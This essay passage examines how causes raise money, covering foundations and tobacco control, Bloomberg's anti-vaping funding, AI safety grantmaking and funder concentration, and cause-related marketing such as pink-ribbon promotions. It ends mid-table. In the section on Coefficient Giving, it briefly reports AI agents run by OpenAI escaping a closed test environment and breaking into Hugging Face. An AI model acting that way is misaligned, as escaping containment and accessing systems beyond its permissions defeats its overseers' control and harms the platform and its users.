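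Defenders of large donors can point out that governments had far more money than donors but spent little of it on reducing smoking. In the decade to 2008, American states received $203.5 billion from tobacco taxes and legal settlements with the industry. They spent $6.5 billion of it, or 3%, on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *A Decade of Broken Promises* (2008). The health groups behind that report wanted the states to spend more, but the gap is too large to be explained by how they presented the figures.

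### What the evaluations found

In 2009 the foundation hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation to assess two decades of work. The evaluators reported that 19.7% of adults smoked in 2007, the lowest rate of the period, and commissioned Chaloupka to estimate how much the new policies had contributed. Chaloupka (2011) used a computer model of the smoking population to estimate that higher taxes, price rises caused by the 1998 legal settlement and state smoke-free laws together reduced the number of smokers in 2010 by 5.3 million. He estimated that these policies had prevented about 60,000 deaths by then and would prevent 2.1 million by 2063 if they stayed in place. He left out local laws and advertising campaigns, so the true effect of tobacco control could be larger.

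However, these numbers measure the policies, which other people had also fought for. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) explains that nobody could fairly divide the credit among the funders and advocates, so the evaluators assessed "what they did together". They could match the total number of new state laws to the overall level of the foundation's grants, but couldn't trace any particular law to the foundation's money. Chaloupka was also an awkward choice of assessor because the foundation had funded some of his earlier research.

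The evaluators nevertheless calculated that the foundation had spent $29 for each potential year of life saved. At that rate, $700 million would have saved about 24 million years, more than the 60,000 deaths prevented by 2010 can account for, so most of them must come from the projection to 2063. The calculation also attributes all of those years to the foundation's spending, although a body created by the 1998 settlement was spending $100 million to $200 million a year on advertisements against smoking. But even if the foundation deserves only 1% of the credit, the cost is $2,900 per year of life, which is cheap by the standards of American medicine.

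The foundation's share of the credit may still be close to zero. Cigarette consumption per person had been falling for decades before the foundation arrived, and the federal government became more active at about the same time. The reviewer for Open Philanthropy found that the main histories of the fight against tobacco hardly mention the foundation. Historians tend to write more about lawsuits and hearings than about grants, so the omission is weak evidence that the foundation didn't matter. But the foundation's own accounts seldom explain how its grants changed a legislator's mind. It probably sped up the new laws, but nobody knows by how much.

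### Bloomberg's billion

Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, took the same approach to poorer countries. Bloomberg Philanthropies says it has committed $1.58 billion to reducing tobacco use since 2005, including $420 million pledged in 2023. It supports smoke-free laws, advertising bans and similar measures. One part of the programme gave 500 grants totalling $100 million to governments and independent groups in more than 70 countries, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use Awards 500 Grants Since 2007*.

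According to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use*, the number of people living under at least one of the policies the foundation promotes has risen from 1 billion to about 5 billion since 2007, and the world's smoking rate has fallen from 22.7% to 17.5%. But these figures only compare before and after, and smoking might have fallen without the foundation's work.

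*Impact of India’s National Tobacco Control Programme on bidi and cigarette consumption* compared 42 districts that had joined the programme with districts that hadn't. Smoking fell in both groups, and the programme made no significant difference. Bloomberg did not run that programme, so the result doesn't measure the effect of his money. But a donor can pay for expertise that a government doesn't use. In Poland, Bloomberg's grants supported local work and sent activists to the United States for training, but the health ministry apparently never used what they had learned, according to *Organizational and Financial Analysis of Polish Tobacco Control Program in 2000–2018*.

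### The fight over vaping

In 2019 Bloomberg committed $160 million over three years to a campaign, led by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, against flavoured e-cigarettes. Bloomberg Philanthropies justified the spending by citing a 78% rise in vaping among high-school students in a single year. Five more states soon banned flavoured e-cigarettes, and vaping by schoolchildren fell sharply in 2020.

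Some of the most experienced people in tobacco control thought the campaign against vaping was a mistake, as the journalist Marc Gunther reported in *Bloomberg’s Millions Funded an Effective Campaign Against Vaping* (2021). E-cigarettes contain addictive nicotine but are much less dangerous than burning tobacco, and some smokers use them to quit. Kenneth Warner, a former dean of public health at the University of Michigan, helped build a model in which e-cigarettes prevented more deaths than they caused under all but the worst assumptions. Steven Schroeder, who had led the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's campaign, complained that smokers had "fallen off the radar". Economists found that a steep tax on e-cigarettes in Minnesota had increased adult smoking.

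Critics of Bloomberg's funding complained that it had left only one side of a scientific dispute over vaping able to campaign. Harm reduction means offering people a safer version of a risky habit when they won't give it up. Ethan Nadelmann, who founded a group that campaigns for it in drug policy, said there was "essentially, no philanthropic funding to support harm reduction". The American Cancer Society, which received Bloomberg money, once told smokers that switching completely to e-cigarettes was better than continuing to smoke, but later told them not to use e-cigarettes to quit. Bloomberg refused the critics' request for a private meeting, according to *Bloomberg Refuses Proposed Discussion of Vaping*, an article on the strongly pro-vaping site Vaping360.

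Bloomberg's allies reply that they changed their minds because of the evidence. The Cancer Society blamed the growth of vaping and the government's failure to regulate it. Matthew Myers, head of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, said the harm to children far outweighed any proven benefit to adult smokers. Several scientists with no stake in the campaign shared his concern. The timing also supports the allies' account, because the Food and Drug Administration and the surgeon general had declared youth vaping an epidemic in 2018, a year before the $160 million.

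The complaint doesn't depend on Bloomberg having bought anyone's opinion, and there is no good evidence that he did. If a field has one dominant donor, the people that donor disagrees with may have no one to fund them, and the public hears less of their case. Vaping companies had plenty of money and outspent Bloomberg in San Francisco, but a health expert who took their money would have lost credibility. The critics were not a fringe, since Gunther notes in *Philanthro-colonialism* that most former presidents of the main scientific society for nicotine research wanted to keep e-cigarettes available to adult smokers.

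### Berger's case for acting before governments

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, argues that AI safety needs large donors because the alternatives are too slow or have a conflict of interest. He told Semafor in September 2026 that government is "not going to move as fast" as philanthropy, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Britain, the United States and other countries have set up public AI safety institutes, but he says these have struggled to keep staff. Donors can pay for research and train experts now, and regulators can hire some of those experts later.

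His example is Redwood Research, to which Coefficient awarded $36,566,000 in November 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then called in Redwood and METR, another nonprofit that studies AI risks. Redwood's skilled team was available because a donor had funded it before anyone needed it. Its chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises, TNW reported.

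The example is weaker evidence that philanthropy can substitute for government. OpenAI chose its investigators and gave them access. If it had refused, Redwood could have done nothing, whereas a regulator with legal powers could have insisted. Berger claims only that donors can do preparatory work for regulators, and the investigation fits that claim well.

Coefficient also began funding AI safety early, in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when Berger himself doubted that the subject was so important. In 2019 it made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers whose first class had five people. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its former students work full-time in AI safety and security. Small donors would have been a poor source of money for this in 2019 because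 few of them had heard of the problem, whereas the March of Dimes could appeal to parents who already feared polio. Berger picked MATS as an example of success, so a fair test would also count early grants that failed.

Berger makes a broader argument in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 debate with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich. (Coefficient helps fund the magazine.) He says voters and markets neglect people who have neither votes nor money. The children who need a malaria vaccine can't vote in American elections and can't pay drug companies enough to develop one. A rich donor can act for them without first winning over a majority.

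Reich replies that a large gift is also an exercise of power over public life, which taxpayers subsidise through tax relief on donations. He would accept philanthropists paying for long experiments and then asking elected governments to adopt the ones that work. Berger thinks this standard leaves too little room for private conscience, since a large gift comes from the same wish to help as a small one. The motives may be the same, but a $30 gift to Greenpeace can't change what a whole field works on. They are closer on practical matters. Both think philanthropists should take long-term risks that governments avoid, and Reich recommends that newly rich AI employees give through organisations such as Coefficient instead of leaving the money in investment accounts.

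### Lewars's case for several large funders

Jack Lewars accepts most of the case for large donors but wants more of them. In July 2026 he said that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice its size. Lewars advises wealthy donors for a living and runs a small global health fund, so he would gain, as he acknowledges, if new donors took his advice to spread their money around.

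AI safety funding would be much more concentrated if another $1 billion came from Coefficient than if it came from a new funder. On the forecasts for 2026, the field has an effective number of funders of 3.0. Doubling Coefficient's $1 billion would lower that to 2.0, while adding a new funder with $1 billion would raise it to 3.8.

Lewars prefers a more demanding test: whether anyone else could become a group's main funder if the present one left. He thinks many of Coefficient's grantees would fail it. One programme officer's uncertain judgement can then decide whether a group survives, and grantees spend time guessing what their funder wants. A scandal or a change of strategy at one funder can also damage a whole field, as happened in nuclear policy when the MacArthur Foundation left. Lewars's own example is the FTX Foundation, which supplied only a small part of its field's money but did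 great damage when it collapsed in 2022 with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

He also expects separate organisations to make better decisions. Every grantmaker has blind spots, and people who share an office and a boss are less likely to notice one another's. A dominant funder influences which ideas anyone examines, because smaller funders tend to follow its assessments. One organisation is also unlikely to be good at making grants of every size. A new group may need $100,000 before its money runs out, while a $100 million grant requires months of checking.

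His last reason is that large grantmakers may not be able to grow fast enough to distribute the new money. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion for charity. Giving away 10% of that would take $37 billion a year. Coefficient directed just over $1 billion in 2025 and GiveWell $418 million, and Lewars doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double in a year. If both doubled two years in a row, they would direct about $5.7 billion a year between them, so much of the new money would go unspent if donors relied on them alone.

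This part of the argument depends heavily on how fast the new donors give. Reich says rich Americans have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year. At 1.5%, the $370 billion would yield about $5.6 billion a year, which the two organisations could just about handle. Berger expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow the advice of organisations like his. If he is right, other large funders will appear whether or not anyone plans for them.

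### The objections, and the most optimistic funder

Lewars concedes that new funders would probably choose worse grants at first. Coefficient and GiveWell have years of experience, and rivals might hire away their staff, which would produce several organisations with the same opinions. He argues that the short-term loss is worth accepting, and that donors can reduce it by expanding existing medium-sized funders. He also thinks there are plenty of able people outside the usual circles, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. This last argument is more convincing for global health than for AI safety, where relevant experience is scarcer.

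Two funders may also give large sums to the same group without knowing about each other's grants. They can prevent this by talking to each other, but that takes time. Lightcone Commons already partly solves this problem, because its members split the cost of projects they agree on.

The most serious objection is what the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. If any funder can act alone, a harmful project goes ahead when just one of them misjudges it. In AI safety, such a project could be research meant to make AI safer that instead helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly backing a particular harmful project, and a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular good one. If they decide independently, the chances that each project gets funded are as follows.

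| Number of funders | Somebody backs the harmful project | Nobody backs the good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 3% |
| 15 | 54% | under 0.01% |

Lewars answers that he wants a handful of professional funders, not a hundred, and expects fewer than fifteen of comparable size. With these invented numbers, fifteen would already be too many if the harmful project could do serious damage. Going from one funder to two looks much better, because it halves the risk of missing the good project and raises the risk of backing the harmful one by five percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to back a harmful project than to miss a good one, which nobody has measured for AI safety.

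He adds that a single funder can also make a terrible mistake, with no peer to dissuade it. He notes that Bostrom and his colleagues recommended that people in this position share information and give weight to one another's judgement, not that they hand the decision to one person. If three funders with the same 5% error rate went ahead only when at least two agreed, the chance of backing the harmful project would fall below 1%. But they would also turn down a good project that only one of them understood, and Lewars wants more funders partly so that somebody will pay for such projects. He could propose that funders consult one another only about projects that might do serious harm, and decide separately about the rest.

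His plan has another weakness when applied to AI safety. He names Anthropic's co-founders and the OpenAI Foundation among the few donors rich enough to rival Good Ventures. Several foundations holding Anthropic shares would have different staff and might make different mistakes, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce all their assets at once.

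## The case for and against raising money through what people buy

Shoppers are another possible source of money, and they far outnumber both rich donors and subscribers to campaign groups. A cause can reach them through a company's packaging without paying for postage. But the company wants something in return, and how much the cause gets depends largely on the contract between them.

### How an agreement works

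In cause-related marketing, a company may promise to give a few cents for each item sold, or a percentage of the price or the profit. Many agreements cap the total the company will pay, and some also guarantee a minimum even if sales are poor.

A minimum or a cap on a company's donation can mean that a purchase doesn't increase the gift. If a biscuit maker promises 10 cents per packet, with a minimum of $200,000 and a cap of $500,000, only sales between 2 million and 5 million packets change the amount it gives.

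| Packets sold | At 10 cents each | The cause receives | One more packet adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | Nothing |
| 3 million | $300,000 | $300,000 | 10 cents |
| 5 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 8 million | $800,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |

If the company sells 8 million packets at a steady rate over twelve weeks, it reaches the cap in the middle of the eighth week. The last 3 million packets carry the same promise as the others but add nothing to the donation, which averages 6.25 cents per packet over the whole campaign. If the company sells only 1 million packets, the cause receives $200,000, the same amount it would have received with no sales.

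American Express ran a campaign against hunger in the 1990s that set aside 2 cents from every card purchase and raised $5 million, according to PSA Research's *Cause Related Marketing*. The company had capped its gift at that amount, which takes 250 million purchases to reach. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Giving to Increase Profits* (1997), a student columnist reports that a company representative said the campaign always reached the cap. If so, American Express was in effect giving a fixed $5 million, and no cardholder's shopping changed the amount. The hungry were no worse off, but the advertisements misled cardholders about what their purchases did.

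New York's attorney general tried to make such terms easier to see. After a year-long review of breast cancer promotions by more than 150 companies, the office issued voluntary guidance, according to Proskauer's *New York Attorney General Issues Best Practices for Pink Ribbon* (2012). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit lists what companies should print close to the advertising claim: the amount per purchase, any minimum or cap, and anything the shopper must do to trigger the donation. Companies running promotions on social media should end them once they reach the cap, or disclose that they have reached it, according to Mondaq's *NY AG Releases Best Practices for Cause Marketing*. Both are much harder to do when the promotion is printed on boxes already on supermarket shelves.

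The contract also specifies who may use whose name, usually the main thing the company is paying for. In 1997 the American Medical Association agreed to endorse nine of Sunbeam's home health products for a percentage of sales. Consumer groups doubted that doctors could judge products honestly while earning money from them, and the chair of the association's board cancelled the deal within days. Sunbeam sued and got $9.9 million, according to *Philanthropy as Public Relations* (2008), a critical history by the communication scholar Inger Stole. The American Heart Association refuses such deals because it fears for its credibility.

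### American Express and the Statue of Liberty

American Express tried the idea in small local promotions for the arts before running the campaign that made it famous. In the last three months of 1983, the company promised to give 1 cent towards restoring the Statue of Liberty for each card transaction and $1 for each new card. It gave about $1.7 million. According to Raja's *Faux Public Sphere*, it spent about $4 million advertising the campaign, or $2.35 for every dollar donated.

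American Express card use rose 28% in the first month of the campaign and applications for new cards rose 45%. Jerry Welsh, the executive behind the campaign, called these figures "essentially correct" in *An Interview with Cause-Related Marketing Pioneer Jerry Welsh* (2009). Welsh, who had coined the term "cause-related marketing", described it as "marketing through an artful association with a charitable cause" rather than philanthropy. The advertisement's writer explains in *Jeff Atlas Remembers Amex's Statue of Liberty Campaign* (2009) that he gave it a dignified headline so that people wouldn't think American Express was exploiting the statue.

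Critics often compare the $4 million American Express spent on advertising with the $1.7 million the restoration received. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that American Express was being selfless, but it is little help in judging whether the statue benefited. The restoration didn't pay for the advertisements, and a card company would have spent money on advertising anyway. A charity that at best breaks even on its letters to strangers might be happy for a company to spend $2.35 on advertising for every dollar the charity receives.

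A more serious limitation is that cardholders' transactions supplied less than 1% of the $230 million that the foundation in charge wanted for restoring the statue and nearby Ellis Island. By 1985 companies had contributed $90 million for the right to mention the restoration in their advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some Trying to Cash In on Lady Liberty*. The brewer Stroh paid $3 million to be the official beer sponsor. Selling the name raised about fifty times as much as American Express gave through card use. Welsh said the campaign's publicity had raised perhaps ten times the company's donation, but he gave no breakdown, and even that would be far less than the sponsors paid.

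The foundation then had to protect the sponsorship rights it had sold. Anheuser-Busch, a rival brewer that had turned down a sponsorship, ran a commercial showing workmen on scaffolding around the statue's face. The foundation went to court but gave up when proving that viewers had been misled looked too expensive. It also returned at least $250,000 to a commemorative coin seller that had used the connection to the statue without permission. Critics pointed out that companies' gifts were tax-deductible, so taxpayers covered almost half the cost, and that private fundraising added $38 million in fees and management expenses. Congress could have avoided those expenses by paying for the repairs itself.

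### The case for asking shoppers

The main argument for cause-related marketing is that it reaches people who would never answer an appeal. Almost everyone buys groceries, and choosing a brand that supports a cause takes no extra effort. It may also help people who would like to give but don't know how much is appropriate, because the amount is already set. Grolleau, Ibanez and Lavoie (2016), in *Cause-Related Marketing of Products with a Negative Externality*, mention this possibility but say researchers have yet to demonstrate it properly.

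Defenders add that the money is often unrestricted. A company that wants a charity's logo on its packaging has little reason to care which projects the money funds, though a campaign may promise it for something specific, such as AIDS treatment. Even a small unrestricted amount may be valuable to a charity whose grants are mostly for named projects, because the charity can spend it on costs such as rent.

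Charities that have raised money through what people buy seem to like the method. Grolleau and colleagues cite a survey of 154 American nonprofits, which generally got what they expected and reported few drawbacks. The survey can't show how the method would work for a cause that no company wants to be associated with. The managers who answered may also have been defending deals they had arranged.

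Good sales data are harder to find than evidence of favourable opinions. *Cause-Related Marketing as Sales Promotion* (Schamp, Heitmann and colleagues, 2024) analysed 63 campaigns for everyday goods in German shops. The average campaign lasted eleven weeks, gave 3.2% of the product's price to a cause, and raised weekly sales by 4.9%. Unlike ordinary discounts, the campaigns were not followed by a drop in sales.

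These averages suggest that companies make less from such campaigns than critics tend to assume. A brand that normally sells 100,000 packets a week at €2 would sell 104,900 with the campaign and owe the cause 6.4 cents on each, or about €6,700. The extra 4,900 packets would bring in €9,800, so the company would need to keep about 69% of the price as profit to cover the donation from those sales alone, before paying for new packaging. Few grocery brands have margins that high. The company may gain in reputation, or save money by capping its donation. But in an interview for Feng and Bhattacharjya's *Do Good, Sell More*, three of the study's authors said that many brands never repeat these campaigns, possibly because they are unprofitable.

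The results also varied widely. A beer and a honey brand both gave similar amounts to the conservation charity WWF for planting trees. The beer's sales rose 14.4% during the campaign, and the honey's rose 0.4%. The beer was a market leader, cheap for its type and often on special offer, so more shoppers were already looking at it. Schamp and colleagues conclude that people notice a promise to donate only on products they were already considering. A cause therefore needs a popular brand as its partner, but such brands can choose which causes to support.

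In the German shops, price cuts made the charitable promise more effective. But in a Chinese field experiment with more than 40,000 mobile phone customers, combining a large discount with a moderate donation reduced sales, according to Chicago Booth's *The complexity of “cause marketing” campaigns* (2017). The researchers' explanation is that people can't feel generous about buying a bargain. The results may differ because the German shoppers had whole shelves to choose from, where a discount could get a product noticed, while the Chinese customers were considering a single offer for tickets.

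The German study recommends that charities negotiate for a longer campaign instead of concentrating on the amount donated per sale, because the increase in sales holds up from week to week. This advice is sensible only if the cap on donations rises too. With the biscuit maker's $500,000 cap, extending the campaign from twelve weeks to twenty would raise no extra money for the cause.

### The case against it

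The sociologist Samantha King made the best-known case against this kind of fundraising in *Pink Ribbons, Inc.* (2006). In her account, companies helped turn breast cancer from a subject of angry political campaigning into a cheerful one that sold products. Shoppers heard a lot about survivors, screening and the search for a cure, and much less about pollution, poverty or women who couldn't afford a doctor. King's criticism applies even to honest campaigns, because a company could pay every cent it promised and still encourage people to think that buying things was an adequate response to the disease.

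Nonprofit scholar Angela Eikenberry extended the argument to cause marketing in general in *The Hidden Costs of Cause Marketing* (Stanford Social Innovation Review). She accepts that it raises money and publicity, but thinks it teaches people to respond to shared problems as individual shoppers. People can help without making a sacrifice or learning anything about those they are helping. It may also leave them thinking they have done their share, a claim researchers have tested in experiments. And it hides the harm that the products themselves may do, from sweatshop labour to pollution. She would prefer companies to pay decent wages and donors to support grassroots movements.

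Some of these criticisms apply equally to other small gifts. A person who dropped a dime into a collection can for polio didn't have to learn much about the disease or sacrifice much, and the dime still helped pay for a vaccine. Eikenberry's point about harmful products is more specific to fundraising through purchases, because putting a dime in a can doesn't increase sales of anything.

Grolleau and colleagues show how that could happen with a simple model. Everyone values a product at A, and it sells for price p but does harm α. Shoppers care about the harm to different degrees, θ, spread evenly from 0 to 1. A shopper buys if A − θα is at least p, which means θ is at most (A − p)/α. A gift tied to the product makes the harm seem smaller by an amount f, which raises the limit to (A − p)/(α − f).

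With A − p at 0.5 and α at 1, half of shoppers buy the ordinary product. If the gift appears to cancel a fifth of the harm, the limit rises to 0.5/0.8 and 62.5% buy it. Total harm then rises unless the gift actually cancels at least a fifth of the harm. This holds the price fixed and assumes that everyone notices the gift, which is doubtful given the German data. The danger is greatest when a vague promise leads people to overestimate a tiny gift.

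Stole's main objection is that companies don't want to offend customers, so they avoid groups such as Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, and campaigns for gay rights or welfare reform. In *Cause Related Marketing* (2006), Stole asks what might have happened if American Express had chosen AIDS in 1983 instead of the Statue of Liberty, which almost every American admired. A brand manager would probably see a group that wants to halt the most powerful AI systems as more like Planned Parenthood than the Statue of Liberty.

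She also criticises the money that companies spend on promoting their own generosity. Apple, Gap and others licensed the Red brand to raise money for the Global Fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In its first year, Red reportedly raised $18 million while the companies spent about $100 million on promotion. Red said the figures were wrong but didn't provide better ones. By 2009, when Eikenberry was writing, it had raised more than $59 million. The early comparison made Red look worse than it was, because companies pay for launch advertising first and donations follow over several years.

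### Yoghurt, fried chicken and breast cancer

Breast cancer is the obvious test of these arguments because companies took up the cause so eagerly. The Susan G. Komen foundation, the largest American breast cancer charity, raised about $30 million a year from some 130 corporate partnerships, according to Eikenberry. That averages about $230,000 per partner. The $30 million was less than a tenth of Komen's income, which was around $400 million in the year to March 2010. Although Komen is the charity best known for pink products, it got most of its money in other ways, including its sponsored races.

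One of the most familiar partnerships was with Yoplait, a yoghurt brand then sold in America by General Mills. Its "Save Lids to Save Lives" campaign ran from 1999 to 2016, according to David Hessekiel, who follows the cause marketing business. In 2006 Yoplait promised 10 cents for each lid that customers sent in, up to $3 million. Someone who posted three lids that year spent 39 cents on a stamp to make Yoplait give 30 cents, though people who collected lids with friends or at work could get more donated per stamp.

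In 2002 Breast Cancer Action, a small San Francisco group founded by women with the disease, started a campaign called "Think Before You Pink". It urged shoppers to ask how much money a company was giving, who would get it, whether there was a cap, and whether the product might contribute to cancer. The group calculated that a woman would have to eat three Yoplait yogurts a day for four months to raise $36. It refuses money from drug companies and from other businesses that it believes profit from cancer or contribute to it.

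In 2008 Breast Cancer Action asked General Mills to stop making Yoplait with milk from cows treated with rBGH, an artificial growth hormone, because it worried that the milk might increase the risk of breast cancer. The evidence for this was weak, and American regulators considered the milk safe, but General Mills announced in early 2009 that it would stop using milk from treated cows. Yoplait's pink lids had given the campaigners an unusual advantage. After a decade of advertising its concern for women with breast cancer, General Mills could not ignore the complaint as easily as a yoghurt company with no connection to the disease could have.

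The partnership with KFC was harder to defend. In spring 2010 the chain sold fried and grilled chicken in pink buckets and promised Komen 50 cents per bucket, with a minimum of $1 million. In response, Breast Cancer Action ran a campaign called "What the Cluck?" that accused both partners of pinkwashing, the group's word for using breast cancer to sell products that may be linked to the disease. Being overweight increases the risk of breast cancer after menopause, as Komen itself told women.

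Komen answered that KFC's restaurants would carry its health messages into towns where it had no local branch, and that customers could order grilled chicken. It eventually received more than $4.2 million, which it described as its largest single donation. At 50 cents a bucket, that amounts to about 8.4 million buckets. But the restaurants owed the 50 cents when they bought the empty buckets from their supplier, and according to the small print, customers' purchases would not directly increase the total.

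The KFC campaign supports the critics more than the Yoplait one does. Yoplait gave a real sum for each lid, up to its cap, and the promotion lasted long enough for outsiders to win a change in the product. KFC's money was useful too, but the deal gave customers a false impression and attached Komen's name to food that Komen itself advised women to limit. King's broader claim, that companies drew attention away from the causes of the disease, is harder to prove. Komen hadn't abandoned the subject, since it paid for a major Institute of Medicine review of environmental risks, published in 2011. Its heavy loss of donors in 2012 followed a dispute about Planned Parenthood and wasn't caused by the yoghurt and chicken promotions.

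Eikenberry is right that breast cancer got more attention than its share of deaths would justify, since heart disease kills more American women. But polio also got outsized attention decades earlier, without any pink-ribbon products, so marketing can't be the only explanation. The public prefers some causes to others, and companies that follow those preferences probably widen the gap.

### Concerts, ice cream and electricity

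Anti-nuclear campaigners have also sold things to raise money, but they could seldom count on help from a big company. In September 1979, six months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Musicians United for Safe Energy held five nights of "No Nukes" concerts at Madison Square Garden in New York. Jackson Browne, Bonnie Raitt, Graham Nash and John Hall had founded the group with anti-nuclear activists, and Bruce Springsteen was among the performers. A live album and a film followed. The proceeds went to a foundation that made grants to groups opposing nuclear power and promoting solar energy.

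The hall held almost 20,000 people, so with a full house every night, each dollar of the ticket price left after expenses brought the movement nearly $100,000. The concerts also gave the cause a great deal of publicity, including a free rally in Manhattan that drew close to 200,000 people. But they couldn't provide the steady income a local group needs to pay its staff every month. The musicians didn't hold a reunion concert for the cause until 2011, after the Fukushima disaster.

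Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream company, funded advocacy through a product that people could buy every week. In 1988 its co-founder Ben Cohen helped to start 1% for Peace, which wanted the American government to move 1% of its defence budget into peaceful projects such as exchanges with the Soviet Union. The company gave the group a share of the profits from an ice cream bar called the Peace Pop, and explained the idea on the wrapper. The defence budget was almost $300 billion, so campaigners were asking for nearly $3 billion a year, more than any ice cream could raise. The bar probably helped them more by publicising the idea than by raising money. Congress never adopted the proposal, and the group faded away in the 1990s.

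The people of Schönau, a town of about 2,500 in the Black Forest, built a more durable organisation, the power company Elektrizitätswerke Schönau. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, a group of parents began encouraging their neighbours to save electricity. Their regional power company showed no interest in giving up nuclear energy, so they decided to buy the local grid. They won two town referendums, in 1991 and 1996, and took over the grid in 1997 for 5.7 million marks. When Germany opened its electricity market to competition, their company began selling nuclear-free power across the country.

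Its customers pay a surcharge called the *Sonnencent* ("sun cent"). The basic rate has been half a cent per kilowatt-hour, and customers can choose to pay more. A household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays €15, about a tenth of what the average Greenpeace supporter in Germany gives. With 200,000 such households, that comes to €3 million a year. Most of the money helps people build small solar and other clean power plants, more than 2,000 so far, and some supports campaigns to change the energy system. Customers pay the surcharge through their electricity bill for as long as they stay, so nobody has to ask them again each year.

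1% for the Planet spreads a similar commitment across many companies. Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, started it in 2002 with Craig Mathews, who owned a fishing shop in Montana. Member companies give 1% of their annual sales to environmental groups and must prove it to keep using the logo. A promise based on sales is much stricter than one based on profit. A company that keeps 5 cents of each dollar of sales as profit gives up a fifth of that profit, and one that loses money still has to pay. By 2023 members had given more than $500 million.

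That averages roughly $25 million a year, close to what Komen raised from its corporate partners. But each member chooses its own recipients from a list of approved groups, so the money is divided among thousands of organisations. A small group that wins over a local brewery may benefit, but a movement that needs $20 million for one campaign can't raise it this way unless hundreds of companies choose to fund that campaign.

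### Borrowed causes and companies that belong to a movement

American Express, Yoplait and KFC each adopted a cause for a marketing campaign. They could stop when the contract ended, and their managers had no duty to continue if sales disappointed. Welsh disliked permanent promotions, which he thought became just another routine marketing cost. American Express's campaign for the Statue of Liberty ran for three months, and KFC sold its pink buckets for about five weeks. Yoplait's campaign lasted seventeen years, but General Mills still decided when to end it.

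Companies founded by campaigners have generally lasted longer, and they support groups that ordinary brands avoid. Working Assets, a San Francisco company founded to raise money for progressive causes, donated 1% of customers' telephone charges and 10 cents for every credit card transaction, ten times what American Express gave per transaction in 1983. Customers voted on how to divide the money among groups working on peace, human rights, economic justice and the environment, and the groups could spend it as they chose. The company gave $32,000 in 1986, nearly $3 million in 1997 and about $4 million in 2005. Stole calls it "the exception that proves the rule". The company, now called Credo, still sells mobile phone service.

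The comparison favours these companies somewhat, because people remember Schönau and Working Assets and forget the ethical businesses that went bankrupt. Their donations were also modest. Working Assets gave about $4 million a year when Komen's partners were giving several times as much. A company that tells customers about its politics attracts some and loses others, so it may never become a market leader like those that did best in the German study.

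Ownership seems to matter more than who started the company. Ben & Jerry's had sincere founders but also outside shareholders, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it for $326 million. The deal gave an independent board control over the brand's social mission. The board and Unilever later fought over how far that control went, and the other founder, Jerry Greenfield, resigned in 2025, saying the company had lost its independence. Chouinard wanted to keep Patagonia independent, so in 2022 his family put all the voting shares into a trust and gave the rest, 98% of the company, to a nonprofit that can spend the profits on environmental campaigns, including political ones. Patagonia expected to pay the nonprofit about $100 million a year.

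Few movements can expect a clothing billionaire to give them a company, so Schönau is a better guide to what ordinary supporters can do. Its power company now belongs to a cooperative with thousands of members, so no single owner can sell it. But the parents who started it spent a decade getting there, and they had to raise money from donors and small investors to buy the grid before they could collect any from customers.

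## Does one source of money displace another?

Money from shoppers, small donors or foundations can affect how much a movement raises from the other two. Someone who buys a pink-lidded yoghurt to support a charity may feel excused from giving to the next appeal, and a charity that wins a large grant may stop sending appeals. Economists call this crowding out, and they call it crowding in when money from one source attracts more from another.

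The crowd-out rate, c, is the amount a cause loses from other sources for each dollar of new money. If G is the new money, the net gain is G(1 − c). For example, if a company gives a charity $100,000 and the charity's other donors respond by giving $30,000 less, c is 0.3 and the charity gains $70,000. If c is 1, the charity gains nothing, and if c is above 1, it loses money overall. If c is negative, other donors give more, which is called crowding in. At −0.3, the charity would gain $130,000.

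The rate also depends on whether it is measured for one charity or for a whole group of them. If a donor moves $50 from one cancer charity to another, the first loses $50, but cancer charities as a whole lose nothing.

### Do purchases replace gifts?

The best-known evidence that one source of money displaces another is from *Can supporting a cause decrease donations and happiness?*, by the marketing scholar Aradhna Krishna (2011). In her first study, an assistant at a booth in an American student union asked passers-by to give money to a fundraiser for the American Cancer Society. On two evenings the booth only asked for donations. On two others it also sold cans of Red Bull for $2.50, of which 50 cents went to the charity. Only 19 of the 92 gifts came on the evenings when the cans were for sale.

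Krishna then ran two laboratory experiments. In the first, 116 students each had 100 experimental dollars to divide between clothes and an unnamed charity. They earned two real cents for every dollar they spent on clothes and nothing for those they gave away, so a student who gave everything gave up $2 in earnings. For 86 of the students, one item came with a company donation at no extra cost to them, such as $10 on a $90 jacket or $3 on a $20 T-shirt.

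The second experiment gave 92 students the same budget, but showed them pictures of 22 real products, including headphones and a satellite navigation device. They could also give to a charity for children with AIDS in Africa. For 62 of the students, ten of the products came with a company donation, such as $15 on a $100 pair of headphones. One randomly picked student received the products they had chosen.

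| | Gifts without linked products | Gifts with linked products | Company's donations | Total with linked products | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
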